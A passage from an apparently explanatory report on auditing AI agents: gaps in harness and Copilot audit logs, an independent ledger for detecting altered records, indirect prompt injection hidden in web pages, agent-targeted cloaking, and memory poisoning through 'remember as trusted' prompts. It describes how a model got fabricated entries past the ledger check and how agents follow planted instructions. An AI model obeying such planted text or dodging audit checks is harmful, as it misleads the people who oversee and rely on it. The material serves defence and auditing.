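Records were also incomplete when nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model outputs several at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and tells the model to send just one. The saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. It also omits them when a call contains an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, with 37 of 412 calls missing in total.

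For tracing influence, the missing refusals matter at least as much as the missing calls. SWE-agent included each refusal in its next request, so the model read it and could respond to it, but the record doesn't contain it. Ordinary error handling had created an unrecorded channel. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not have identified those 33 without a second record.

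### Why careful reading isn't enough

Dai and colleagues also measured whether readers could spot a false record unaided. They took 115 records from coding tasks and made one change to a copy of each, by removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. The changes were careful enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. Three models and a panel of people then judged each version separately.

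| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall but missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Claude did much better with the invented sentence about passing tests, which it flagged in all 14 records. That sentence described a test run, but the records contained no test output, so the inconsistency was visible. DeepSeek flagged 11 of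 those 14, the same number as among the honest records, so it still couldn't distinguish the two.

The models used the same records to identify the software fault the agent had been working on, and were right in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. But each model overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of its cited evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A confident and correct account of what went wrong is therefore poor evidence that the record behind it is sound. Newer models may catch more of the clumsier edits, but no model can tell a true record from a false one when both contain the same text.

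### Comparing the two records

The study's second record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, comes from the two points a harness can't avoid. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor on the computer logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness can't write to the ledger, and in the main test the harness's only network connection ran through the proxy.

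A program then splits both accounts into units, each a piece of text from the model, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. It checks for units in the ledger that are missing from the harness's record, which reveals omissions, and for units in the record that are missing from the ledger, which reveals fabrications and rewrites. The researchers had to write a short set of rules for each harness's file format, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds to its own record.

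The most convincing test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed its rules before the first run. They altered copies of 66 records, and the checks caught 64 of the alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The omission check correctly flagged 15 of them, which were SWE-agent records with dropped calls. As a control, the researchers compared records with the ledger of a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one.

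The check needed adjustment to reach zero false alarms. With only the exemptions named in advance, it wrongly flagged 37 of an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy. Further exemptions reduced this to one. A company that adopts the method should expect a similar period of tuning and should examine each exemption closely, since it can also hide a real alteration. In a later test with another harness, Cline, an exemption for shortened outputs hid a test result that the researchers had changed from failed to passed.

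The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it try to get fabrications past the reverse check. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run, because the check only tested whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. After the first round of attacks, the researchers added a stricter rule under which each appearance could support only one entry, with an exception for tool outputs. The stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised a few false alarms on Cline's records.

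A harness could also give the same false information to the model and the record, and the proxy would then copy it. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results into passes before the model saw them. The proxy alone would have missed this, but the computer's own log of how each process ended revealed the changes in all 11 runs where they occurred and produced no false alarms in 14 runs with unaltered results.

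The method's overhead is low enough for ordinary use. The proxy added about a millisecond per call, and the ledger used 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

### What the ledger cannot show

For the purchasing agent, the comparison would report the eight uncited pages and the notes file if they reached the model as tool results. It would probably miss the memory note, because a harness can put a stored note in the prompts it writes without any tool call, and neither check examines those prompts. It would miss the new tool description for much the same reason. The proxy would still have a copy of the note, because it logs each request in full. An auditor who wants to know everything the model received has to extend the comparison to the whole request.

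The ledger also shows only that text passed a certain point, so the auditor still wouldn't know who wrote a web page, whether it was true or whether it affected the order. Dai and colleagues similarly point out that the ledger proves that the agent made a statement, but not that the statement was right.

A harness could also change the details of a run's last tool output, and neither part of the ledger would show the change. The proxy never handles that output, and the computer's log shows only whether the process succeeded or failed.

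Everything so far depends on the honesty of whoever runs the proxy and the monitor. If the purchasing company runs both the harness and the ledger, a supplier that lost the contract might reasonably distrust both. Comparing the ledger with the model provider's own copies of the calls can help. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and each matched the ledger exactly. For two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so the rest could not be checked this way.

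The study covered coding tasks of seven minutes or less. Agents that run continuously for weeks and share files with other agents would produce far more material to reconcile, so the same detection rates may not hold.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot's missing file names

Customers who use an agent as a hosted service usually can't place a proxy inside it, and the vendor writes the log. They can still perform an action, note it, and check whether it appears in the log. Their notes then serve as the second record.

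Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot this way in July 2025. Copilot can summarise a company's files for an employee, and the audit log is supposed to show which files it used. According to Microsoft's documentation, one field in the log holds references to all the resources Copilot accessed for a request. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman describes asking Copilot to summarise a file and not to link to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the log didn't show the file.

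An employee could have used this to read confidential files unnoticed before leaving for a competitor. It could also happen by accident. Korman had been trying to trigger log entries for a product test and noticed that some were missing.

Neither Korman nor the press coverage explains the cause. Copilot's software may have built the list of files from the links in the answer rather than from the files it had opened. If so, the log would have presented a declared link as a logged one, and a user could have changed the record by asking for a differently formatted answer.

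Korman reported the problem on 4 July. Copilot's behavior changed within a week, while Microsoft's tracking page still showed that the company was trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft later gave 17 August as the date for a full fix. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It first explained that customers didn't need to take action. When Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", below the "critical" level at which it issues CVEs for cloud services. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

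According to heise's *AI assistant*, the security researcher Michael Bargury had already pointed out the logging errors at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Customers' logs could therefore have been missing file names for a year or more. The fix worked in at least one independent test. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a request for a summary with no link or reference, after which the audit record listed the files. But the fix can't restore missing entries, so a company investigating a leak from before August 2025 can't treat a file's absence from those records as evidence that nobody read it through Copilot.

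### Unlogged changes to Copilot Studio agents

Logs also missed some changes to the agents themselves. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative changes it logs in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test from August 2025. Researchers created an agent, made a series of changes, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list. Four kinds of change left no entry: changing how users sign in to an agent, changing the settings that log its conversations, sharing it and publishing a new version.

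Together these could have hidden an entire attack. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off conversation logging and published the edited agent. They could then have questioned it anonymously from outside the company. The audit log would have shown neither the changes nor the conversation.

Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too and fixed it by 5 October 2025. Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change appeared in the log, but in November the changes to sign-in and to conversation logging were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but when Datadog Security Labs published its findings in March 2026, these changes still appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft had told Datadog a week earlier that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

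Other users reported related problems at about the same time. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) described changing an agent's sign-in settings and finding that the log showed a change of icon instead. An auditor searching for sign-in changes would have missed it. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that, in a test, the separate log for actions in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, such as deploying or removing an agent, covered only agents built in Copilot Studio.

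A known test action can also help an auditor tell a missing record from one they aren't allowed to see. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) covers entries in Microsoft's audit tool that list the files an AI system used but show no prompt. The text may never have reached the tool, or it may be hidden from the auditor's account. Bertram recommends sending one harmless prompt and then checking, in order, whether auditing is on, whether a policy keeps the text, whether the account has permission to read it and whether Microsoft documents the gap as normal.

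In Zhao's terms, a single failed test of this kind can contradict a vendor's claim that it logs every change, but a successful one can't support the claim, because it covers only the actions tried that day. Datadog's tests of the sign-in setting passed in October and failed in November, so an auditor relying on such a test needs to repeat it close to the date of the events being investigated.

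## Tracing retrieved web pages and documents

Suppose the purchasing company starts logging every page its agent fetches, and a proxy's copy confirms that the list is complete. The record now holds ten web addresses instead of two. Anyone investigating the order to supplier C still has to find out what text the agent received from each address and whether that text affected the order.

### Retrieved, in the context, cited, influential

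People might call all ten pages the agent's "sources", but the word covers four different sets.

| Set | Supplier example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved: a search or fetch tool returned the page | Ten pages | The tool's results |
| In the context: the model received the page's text | Ten pages, if the harness passed them all on | A copy of what the harness sent to the model |
| Cited: the agent named the page | Two pages | The agent's answer |
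| Influential: without the page, the order or its probability would have been different | Unknown, from none to ten | Reruns with the page removed or changed |

The model's context may contain less than its tools returned, because the harness may drop low-ranked results or shorten long pages. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question-answering system that gives its model at most 900 characters of each document. A price further down the page would be in the tool's results but not in the model's context.

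The gap between pages visited and pages cited is easier to measure than a page's influence on an answer. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers that eleven search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages and cited five. Google's Gemini models visited a median of four and gave no clickable citation in 92 per cent of answers.

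OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to have no gap between pages visited and pages cited, with a median of two for each. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs, partly because 7 per cent of the cited pages didn't appear in them. If so, the logs mostly listed the pages the models had cited rather than all the pages they had read.

These counts don't show whether the uncited pages changed any answers.

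### Citations for things the model already knew

A model can also cite a page that contributed nothing to its answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused*. They took answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that value with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had relied on the passages, but if it repeated the original, it had relied on what it learned in training.

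Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims tested came from training rather than the retrieved passages. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of those claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A standard automated check of whether a passage supports a claim couldn't distinguish the two kinds. Leave-one-out tests, which remove one passage at a time, did a little better, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

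The percentages depend on how far the substituted date is from the true one. For one model, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when it was off by 120 to 200 years. A model can reject an absurd date more easily, so the method partly measures resistance to bad evidence. The largest model often detected the substitution. In about a quarter of its records, it reported the false date, gave the true one and disputed the source.

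Similarly, the purchasing agent's model may have favored C because of something in its training data and then cited two pages that supported that choice.

### ProvenAI's evidence on uncited pages

Faizan and Alharthi set out to measure the opposite case, in which an uncited document changes the answer. ProvenAI retrieves ten documents for each question, and a small model with 3 billion parameters writes an answer with up to two citations. The system can then remove each document in turn, generate a new answer and calculate a score:

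influence score = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations)

Both changes range from 0 to 1. A document counts as influential if its score is at or above the median for that question, subject to a minimum.

The full evaluation covered 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions usually need facts from two documents. The model answered 53.5 per cent correctly, and its citations scored 71.6 per cent against the benchmark's list of supporting documents. But Faizan and Alharthi switched off the influence test for this run because it would have taken about eleven model runs per question, so the results provide no evidence about uncited influence.

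That evidence comes from a worked example in which the model was asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered yes and cited the right two documents. According to the influence test, the model had used one of these, and the other was a "hallucinated citation". The test also found that seven of the eight uncited documents had influenced the answer.

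I don't think the example is strong evidence. A median threshold marks at least half the documents as influential whenever the median exceeds the minimum, even if none of them matters much. The mean score in the example was also 0.97 out of 1. With ten documents, the lowest score must then have been roughly 0.7 or more, so removing the supposedly unused citation also changed most of the answer's wording or citations.

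Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the uncited passages, about other American film-makers, made the model more inclined to answer "American". But a small model might reword its answer whenever its prompt changes. Counting how often "yes" became "no" would help separate these explanations. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is to count how often the order goes to a different supplier and ignore changes in the accompanying text. Faizan and Alharthi also point out that an unchanged answer wouldn't rule out influence, because the probabilities can shift without changing the words.

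*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) checked whether answers contained the statements that a good medical answer needed, with and without retrieved documents. When the search had found the evidence for a statement and GPT-4o cited it, the share of such statements in its answers rose from 63.7 per cent without the documents to 66.8 per cent with them. When GPT-4o didn't cite the evidence found, the share fell from 63.2 to 58.8 per cent. Retrieved text may therefore have displaced statements the model would otherwise have made. The comparison added or removed all the documents together, so it can't show which one was responsible.

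*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) estimates how much a page appears to shape an answer's text and structure. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of such measures, treats them as proxies. None of these studies reports how often uncited pages change what an agent does.

### Pages that change after the visit

To test any page's influence, the company needs the text that the agent read. A logged address may no longer lead to it.

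Ordinary pages vary from minute to minute as headlines, advertisements and timestamps change. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) fetched pages from popular sites several times within a minute or two, using the same browser settings. A simple text comparison showed differences on 7.2 per cent of sites. An investigator who fetches pages again weeks later should expect more differences.

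Harmful text can disappear too. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web data, mostly from October 2025, for instructions aimed at AI systems. When they revisited the pages in January 2026, about 34 per cent of the instructions placed in the pages' HTML elements had gone. Some probably disappeared for innocent reasons, such as a job advertisement expiring. But of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an instruction then. Finding no suspicious text on a page now therefore doesn't show that the page was clean when the agent read it.

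### Pages that treat agents differently

A site can also send different text to different visitors at the same moment. Software that requests a page normally sends its name in a field called User-Agent. OpenAI's page fetcher, for example, uses the name ChatGPT-User. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues requested the same pages from 4,705 of the most popular sites both under this name and as an ordinary Chrome browser, changing nothing else.

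| Response to the name ChatGPT-User | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Same page as the browser | 74% |
| Different page | 5% |
| Refusal | 21% |

They also visited pages repeatedly in a browser to estimate normal variation, and counted a page as different only if the difference exceeded that variation. Sites refused an invented research bot much less often, at 5.7 per cent, so most of the refusals depended on the bot's name.

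The refusal figure overstates the problem for at least one large AI company. Many sites refuse requests that claim to come from a known agent but arrive from the wrong network. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it, and the real fetcher retrieved 77 per cent of them. A company that runs its own agent under a well-known name could fare worse.

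A log that records only addresses has the same entry whether the agent read the page or received a refusal notice. When Chen and colleagues gave models the refusal notice instead of the real page, the answers changed materially more often than they did between two browser visits, by 83 to 100 percentage points depending on the model. If supplier B's site had refused the purchasing agent, B's address would still be among the ten.

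Most of the altered pages had little to do with AI. The invented bot received a different page on 2.9 per cent of sites, compared with 4.6 per cent for ChatGPT-User. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers never received. Three carried software documentation or notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent every AI visitor a page containing a bank's sponsored copy, but left that copy out for people and Google's search crawler.

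About 17 per cent of the domains publish an llms.txt file, which is meant for language models, and roughly 70 sites use theirs to tell models how to describe them or which products to recommend. In tests, these instructions raised the share of answers that followed them by about 7 percentage points, whether or not the researchers warned the model that the text was untrusted. The files are public, but a buyer checking a supplier's home page would have no reason to open one.

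These figures could understate the amount of tailored content. The method compares text, so it misses changes to images. It would also miss most pages that sites show only to visitors verified as real agents, because the researchers could test only one verified fetcher.

### Text that people don't see

Even when a site sends everyone the same page, a person and an agent may read different text. Web pages contain comments, metadata and other text that browsers don't display, and designers can hide ordinary text by making it tiny or matching its color to the background. An agent's harness may extract all of this text and pass it to the model.

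In indirect prompt injection, someone puts instructions into content that an agent will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's request. These instructions are often in hidden text. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 of them, 87 per cent of which were invisible to an ordinary visitor. They appeared on only about eight in every million pages of the main dataset. Many tried to block or disrupt automated readers, but 1,040 promoted a company's content or products, the kind of most concern for a purchasing agent.

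Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, experiments and simple attempts at promotion. The number of malicious cases grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low base.

How the harness converts a page affects the risk. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, with each page in four formats. Models obeyed in 3.9 per cent of trials with plain text and 1.1 per cent with HTML, where the surrounding code can reveal that the text was hidden. Part of this difference arose because some models failed on the longer HTML input and produced no usable summary. Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, at 8 per cent, while models from closed providers such as OpenAI obeyed in 0.6 per cent of trials overall. The tests covered only summaries, so they don't give a rate for agents that can place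 orders.

### Pages the search never offered

A log of ten retrieved addresses doesn't show which other pages could have been retrieved instead. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that AI search engines rewrite each question into new queries every time they answer, rank pages by how well they match those queries, and mostly cite the top-ranked pages. Their rankings differ from Google's and Bing's. In controlled experiments, changing the order of the sources also changed the model's choices.

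If a page describing supplier B's lower price ranked eleventh, the purchasing agent may never have seen it. The ten retrieved pages wouldn't reveal the omission, and the buyer couldn't reliably recover the ranking by entering the original request into a search engine. The record should include the queries that the agent or search service actually used and the results in their original order.

### What stored copies, hashes and search results prove

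These gaps need different records.

| Record | Cost | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy of the page | Highest: storage, plus privacy and copyright duties | The text the agent's software received | Who wrote the text and whether it mattered |
| Hash of the page's content | A few dozen bytes per page | Whether a copy produced later is identical | The text itself, if nobody kept a copy |
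| Queries and results in order | Small | What the search offered and how it ranked the pages | What the pages contained and why they ranked as they did |
| Second fetch as an ordinary browser | At least one more request per page | Whether another visitor received different text | Why the text differed |

As with other records, a copy made by a second writer is worth more than the harness's own.

Many companies can manage the storage costs. The main dataset that Khodayari and colleagues used held about 200 tebibytes for 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly 180 kilobytes each. At that size, the purchasing agent's ten pages would take less than two megabytes before compression. Personal data and copyrighted text in the saved pages may be harder to deal with than disk space.

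A content hash takes much less storage than a full copy of the page, but it helps mainly when someone else, such as the site's owner or a web archive, kept an exact copy. Fetching the page again will often fail to produce a match, because even a changed timestamp alters the hash. Strauss and colleagues propose a different identifier for search logs, typically a hash of the page's address, which stays the same however much the page changes.

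The company should keep both the original response and the text that the harness extracted from it. The extracted text shows what the model could have read, and a proxy that logs whole requests already records it. The original shows whether a person would have seen the same words. An investigator with only the extracted text might find a sentence praising supplier C but couldn't tell that it was hidden on the page.

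Chen and colleagues recommend that services answering questions from the web fetch pages a second time, using a browser. The services could then flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. The browser visit has to happen at almost the same time as the agent's, and another browser visit helps show how much the page varies on its own.

### What an attacker gains from an ordinary log entry

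If one of the eight uncited pages contained hidden text promoting C, its entry in a log of addresses would look the same as the other nine, showing a successful fetch and no warning.

This helps the attacker. The site's owner can remove the text after the order, so an investigator who opens the address will find a normal page. If the site sends the text only to agents, the owner doesn't need to remove it. The company can't tell which page to block, so it must either distrust all ten or leave the harmful one available for the next purchase. The attacker can also claim that C won on price, and nothing in the record contradicts this.

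Citations can make the false account more convincing. Khodayari and colleagues found 542 instructions, all on two hosts, telling models to treat a page as authoritative and cite it. An agent that obeyed would produce a declared link the attacker had chosen. A reviewer who trusted its citations would then count the harmful page as evidence for the decision.

A stored copy removes much of this protection because it preserves the hidden text after the page changes, but the investigator still has to connect that text to the order.

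### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to make that connection from an agent's log. The user specifies which tools return untrusted content and which take sensitive actions, and NeuroTaint looks for a route from one to the other.

In one example, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to put a confidential patient note into its report in different words. The report repeats no sentence from the note word for word, so a search for copied text would fail. NeuroTaint checks for shared wording and then compares meanings, using a model that turns passages into numerical vectors. For long pages, it also compares smaller pieces so that it doesn't miss a short harmful passage surrounded by harmless text.

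In the second case, a planted search result made an AutoGen agent send data out instead of running code. When NeuroTaint finds no matching content in an action, it gives a language model the agent's history, with the suspect source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have taken the action. The answer is another model's prediction, and nobody reruns the agent to check it.

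In the third case, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast from a document to its memory in one session and uses it in a report in another session three days later. NeuroTaint stores a label with the saved text and restores the label when the agent retrieves the text, so the report is still linked to the original document.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content affected the sensitive action in half of the scenarios. They used the F1 score to compare the system with FIDES, which restricts actions according to labels on data. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

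| Test | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| TaintBench | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| InjecAgent, basic version | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| ToolEmu, selected cases | 0.760 | 0.760 |

NeuroTaint's large lead is on the benchmark that Cai and colleagues built around the kinds of influence their system was designed to find. The systems scored almost the same on the two outside benchmarks. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions but not the source of the influence, so their results can't confirm or refute NeuroTaint's main advantage.

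NeuroTaint normally required a similarity of 0.60 to report a match in meaning, but "safe-control policies" used 0.95. If those policies applied to the scenarios where nothing harmful had spread, the threshold was highest where false alarms could occur, and the reported precision would be too high.

NeuroTaint's F1 score fell to between 0.66 and 0.68 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent. Much of this drop may come from the benchmark's scoring rather than from NeuroTaint. Stronger models sometimes refused the harmful step, which left no influence to find, but the benchmark still counted the scenario as a miss.

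The weakness most relevant to the supplier case is false positives caused by topical overlap. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the action resembles an untrusted source only because both concern the same subject. NeuroTaint wrongly reported influence in all 14, and FIDES did so in 9. The purchasing agent's ten pages presumably discuss the same few suppliers, and its order is a short text naming one of them. NeuroTaint would probably match that order to every page that mentions C. Once it found matching text, it would not test whether the agent would have chosen C without the page.

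## Tracing memory and state shared with other users and agents

The note calling supplier C trusted is harder to trace than the ten web pages. It has no address where an auditor could look for an original, and it may date from a session weeks before the purchase. An auditor with a full copy of the context can read the note but still has to find out who wrote it and on what basis.

### How text enters memory and returns

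*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways text can enter an agent's memory. A user can ask the agent to remember something, or the harness can save a summary of a conversation. The agent can store something it read on a web page, and in some systems one agent can pass memories to another. Software may later shorten the text, merge it with other entries or delete it.

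The buyer may have typed the note about C, the harness may have written it after a session in which the agent read C's website, or an agent in another department may have shared it.

An agent can retrieve stored text by calling a memory tool, and the harness logs the call and its result like any other tool call. With implicit retrieval, the harness searches the memory itself and adds what it finds to the context before calling the model. The agent makes no tool call, so even a complete log of tool calls has no entry for the text. OpenTelemetry's newer record type for memory searches could fill this gap, but only if developers have written the code to use it and turned on content capture.

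A delay between writing and use makes an attack harder to trace. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests attacks that store harmful content during one request and take effect during a later, unrelated one. The log of the later request contains no hostile input from outside, because the harmful text comes from saved state. Agents that mostly resisted attacks within a single interaction were still vulnerable to the delayed version. Reusable skills, which are stored procedures that the agent applies to new tasks, were the most vulnerable form of saved state. If an agent reads ten web pages and then makes a purchase, an auditor who reads only the log of that purchase could find ten harmless pages and miss an attack that began a month earlier.

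### Whether a memory lookup appears in the log

A 2026 study by Leong compares the traces left by tool calls and implicit retrieval. In the experiments, an attacker plants a rule that an agent should send emails to the attacker's address. A user later asks for an ordinary email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends it to an unauthorised address. Leong checks whether the log records a memory lookup before the email.

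When the agent could get the rule only by calling a memory tool, all 289 successful attacks left this trace. The attacks covered four models and 87 scenarios, some of which involved sharing a document instead of sending an email. The setup almost guarantees this result, because an agent can't use an address it hasn't read. The evidence is also weaker than the number 289 suggests, because repeated runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. If each scenario counts only once, none of the planned groups of tests can rule out an exception rate of 10 per cent, and one group can't rule out even 35 per cent.

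When the harness itself put the rule into the context, the trace could be missing from the log. In one group of 53 successful attacks, the log showed neither a memory lookup nor a save before the email.

In the tests with implicit retrieval, the trace was missing because the agent either had no memory tool or had one whose store didn't hold the rule. These tests therefore don't measure a rate of evasion. Earlier drafts of the study described some of the missing lookups as agents declining to use an available tool. Leong withdrew that interpretation after a follow-up that kept the rule in the context and varied only what the store held. The agent retrieved the rule from memory in all 108 runs in which the store contained it, and in none of the 108 in which it didn't, so having the rule in the context didn't stop the agent from looking it up.

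A lookup is also poor evidence of an attack, because harmless agents consult their memory before sending emails too. In an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 runs, flagging any lookup followed by an email produced false alarms on 24.7 to 57.6 per cent of harmless runs, depending on the conditions. If one run in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4 per cent of alarms would be real. Leong once recommended the pattern as a first filter but has withdrawn that advice. The current version also drops an evaluation on 965 sessions because the released files can't reproduce it.

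A company can restore the missing trace by having the harness log its own memory searches as if they were tool calls. Each entry needs to identify the text the search returned. In 12 of 40 successful attacks in which the harness supplied the rule, the agent also looked up unrelated facts before sending the email. An investigator who saw only that a lookup had occurred could have blamed the wrong memory.

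Logging writes also helps. In one set of 28 attacks with no lookup in the log, the log still recorded the agent saving something to memory before it sent the email in 24 of them. When Leong reran the tests and recorded the saved text, it was the attacker's rule in all 37 cases where a save preceded a successful attack. But 22 of 33 harmless runs also had a save before the email, so a save, like a lookup, gives the investigator something to examine but isn't suspicious in itself.

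Even a full list of retrieved entries can omit something that influenced the search. Some agents store memory as a graph, in which the links between entries help determine what a search returns. An entry could then steer a search towards other entries without being retrieved itself. For example, a planted link might bring up C's good reviews but not its late deliveries. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* that defences which check only the provenance of retrieved records are "blind by construction" in graph memory.

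### Companies that ask to be remembered

A supplier can easily try to plant a note like the one about C. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company, typically "as a trusted source". Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

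Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Free software generates the buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

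These figures count attempts. A link in an email doesn't show that anyone clicked it, that an assistant saved the instruction, or that a saved instruction changed a recommendation, and Microsoft gives no rates for these steps. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviors no longer worked in Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud provider is hypothetical.

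The purchasing company's note might still have begun this way. Suppose the buyer clicked a summary button on C's blog in the spring, and the purchasing agent shares a memory with the buyer's assistant. The prompt would have arrived in the box where the buyer normally types, so the harness would probably have logged it as the buyer's own request. The label "source: user" would correctly identify the channel but wrongly imply that the buyer wrote the prompt.

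Other records can correct this more easily than the harness's log. The company's mail system may hold the link with the full prompt inside it, and its security software may have recorded the click. Microsoft provides queries that search both sources for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" and "trusted". A match from shortly before the note was created would be good evidence of where the wording came from.

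### How summarising removes a note's origin

A harness that stores summaries can lose track of where a text came from, even if no one hides it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow the next time it sets up a monitor. The summary describes this as the user's workflow, so in a later session the agent mistakes it for an established habit of the user and acts on it.

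Xu and colleagues had six language models write memories of sessions that contained an attacker's text. In a separate session, the agent then retrieved the memory and had a chance to take a risky action, such as a purchase. In scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of workplace tasks under attack, the models wrote memories that presented the attacker's text as the user's history, an established workflow or something close to a confirmation in 95.8 to 100 per cent of the malicious cases.

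A summary can remove the signs that a filter looks for while keeping the part that prompts the action. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the memories, 93.3 per cent of attacks succeeded in one set of invented scenarios. A filter for injected prompts did not change that rate. A broader content filter reduced it to 20 per cent but also blocked half of the legitimate actions, and it had no effect on attacks with subtler wording.

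The models that wrote the memories were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and their instructions in this condition didn't ask them to track sources. The results therefore show how easily a careless design loses a text's origin, but not how often commercial products do so.

Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent relied on its notes in the next. The notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and toning them down made the agent rely on them less. Even with no outsider involved, a buyer's remark that C "has been fine so far" could become a note that C is trusted.

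### Influence that survives a clean summary

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated check for hostile language could recognise a harmful note from its text. They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions among AI agents. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other, and the setup was otherwise identical. Later agents saw a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering.

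A toxicity classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counted as clean. Every summary was clean, whether or not the discussion had begun with hostility. Summaries of the hostile discussions left out the insults but still conveyed that a fight was in progress, and later messages in those discussions averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the others.

In that test, the agents could also have been influenced by the message they were answering, which could be hostile. When they saw only the summary, the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.097, which is still substantial. The gap also depends heavily on the model. The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, and with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.015. All the discussions were simulated, and a single classifier did the scoring.

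Cleaning each message before the summariser read it reduced the gap to less than 0.001, whereas rewriting the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086. This gives auditors a reason to want the original messages as well as the summary. A company that keeps only the sentence "C is trusted" can check that it contains nothing offensive or suspicious, but can't find out what the summariser left out.

### Instructions lost through context compaction

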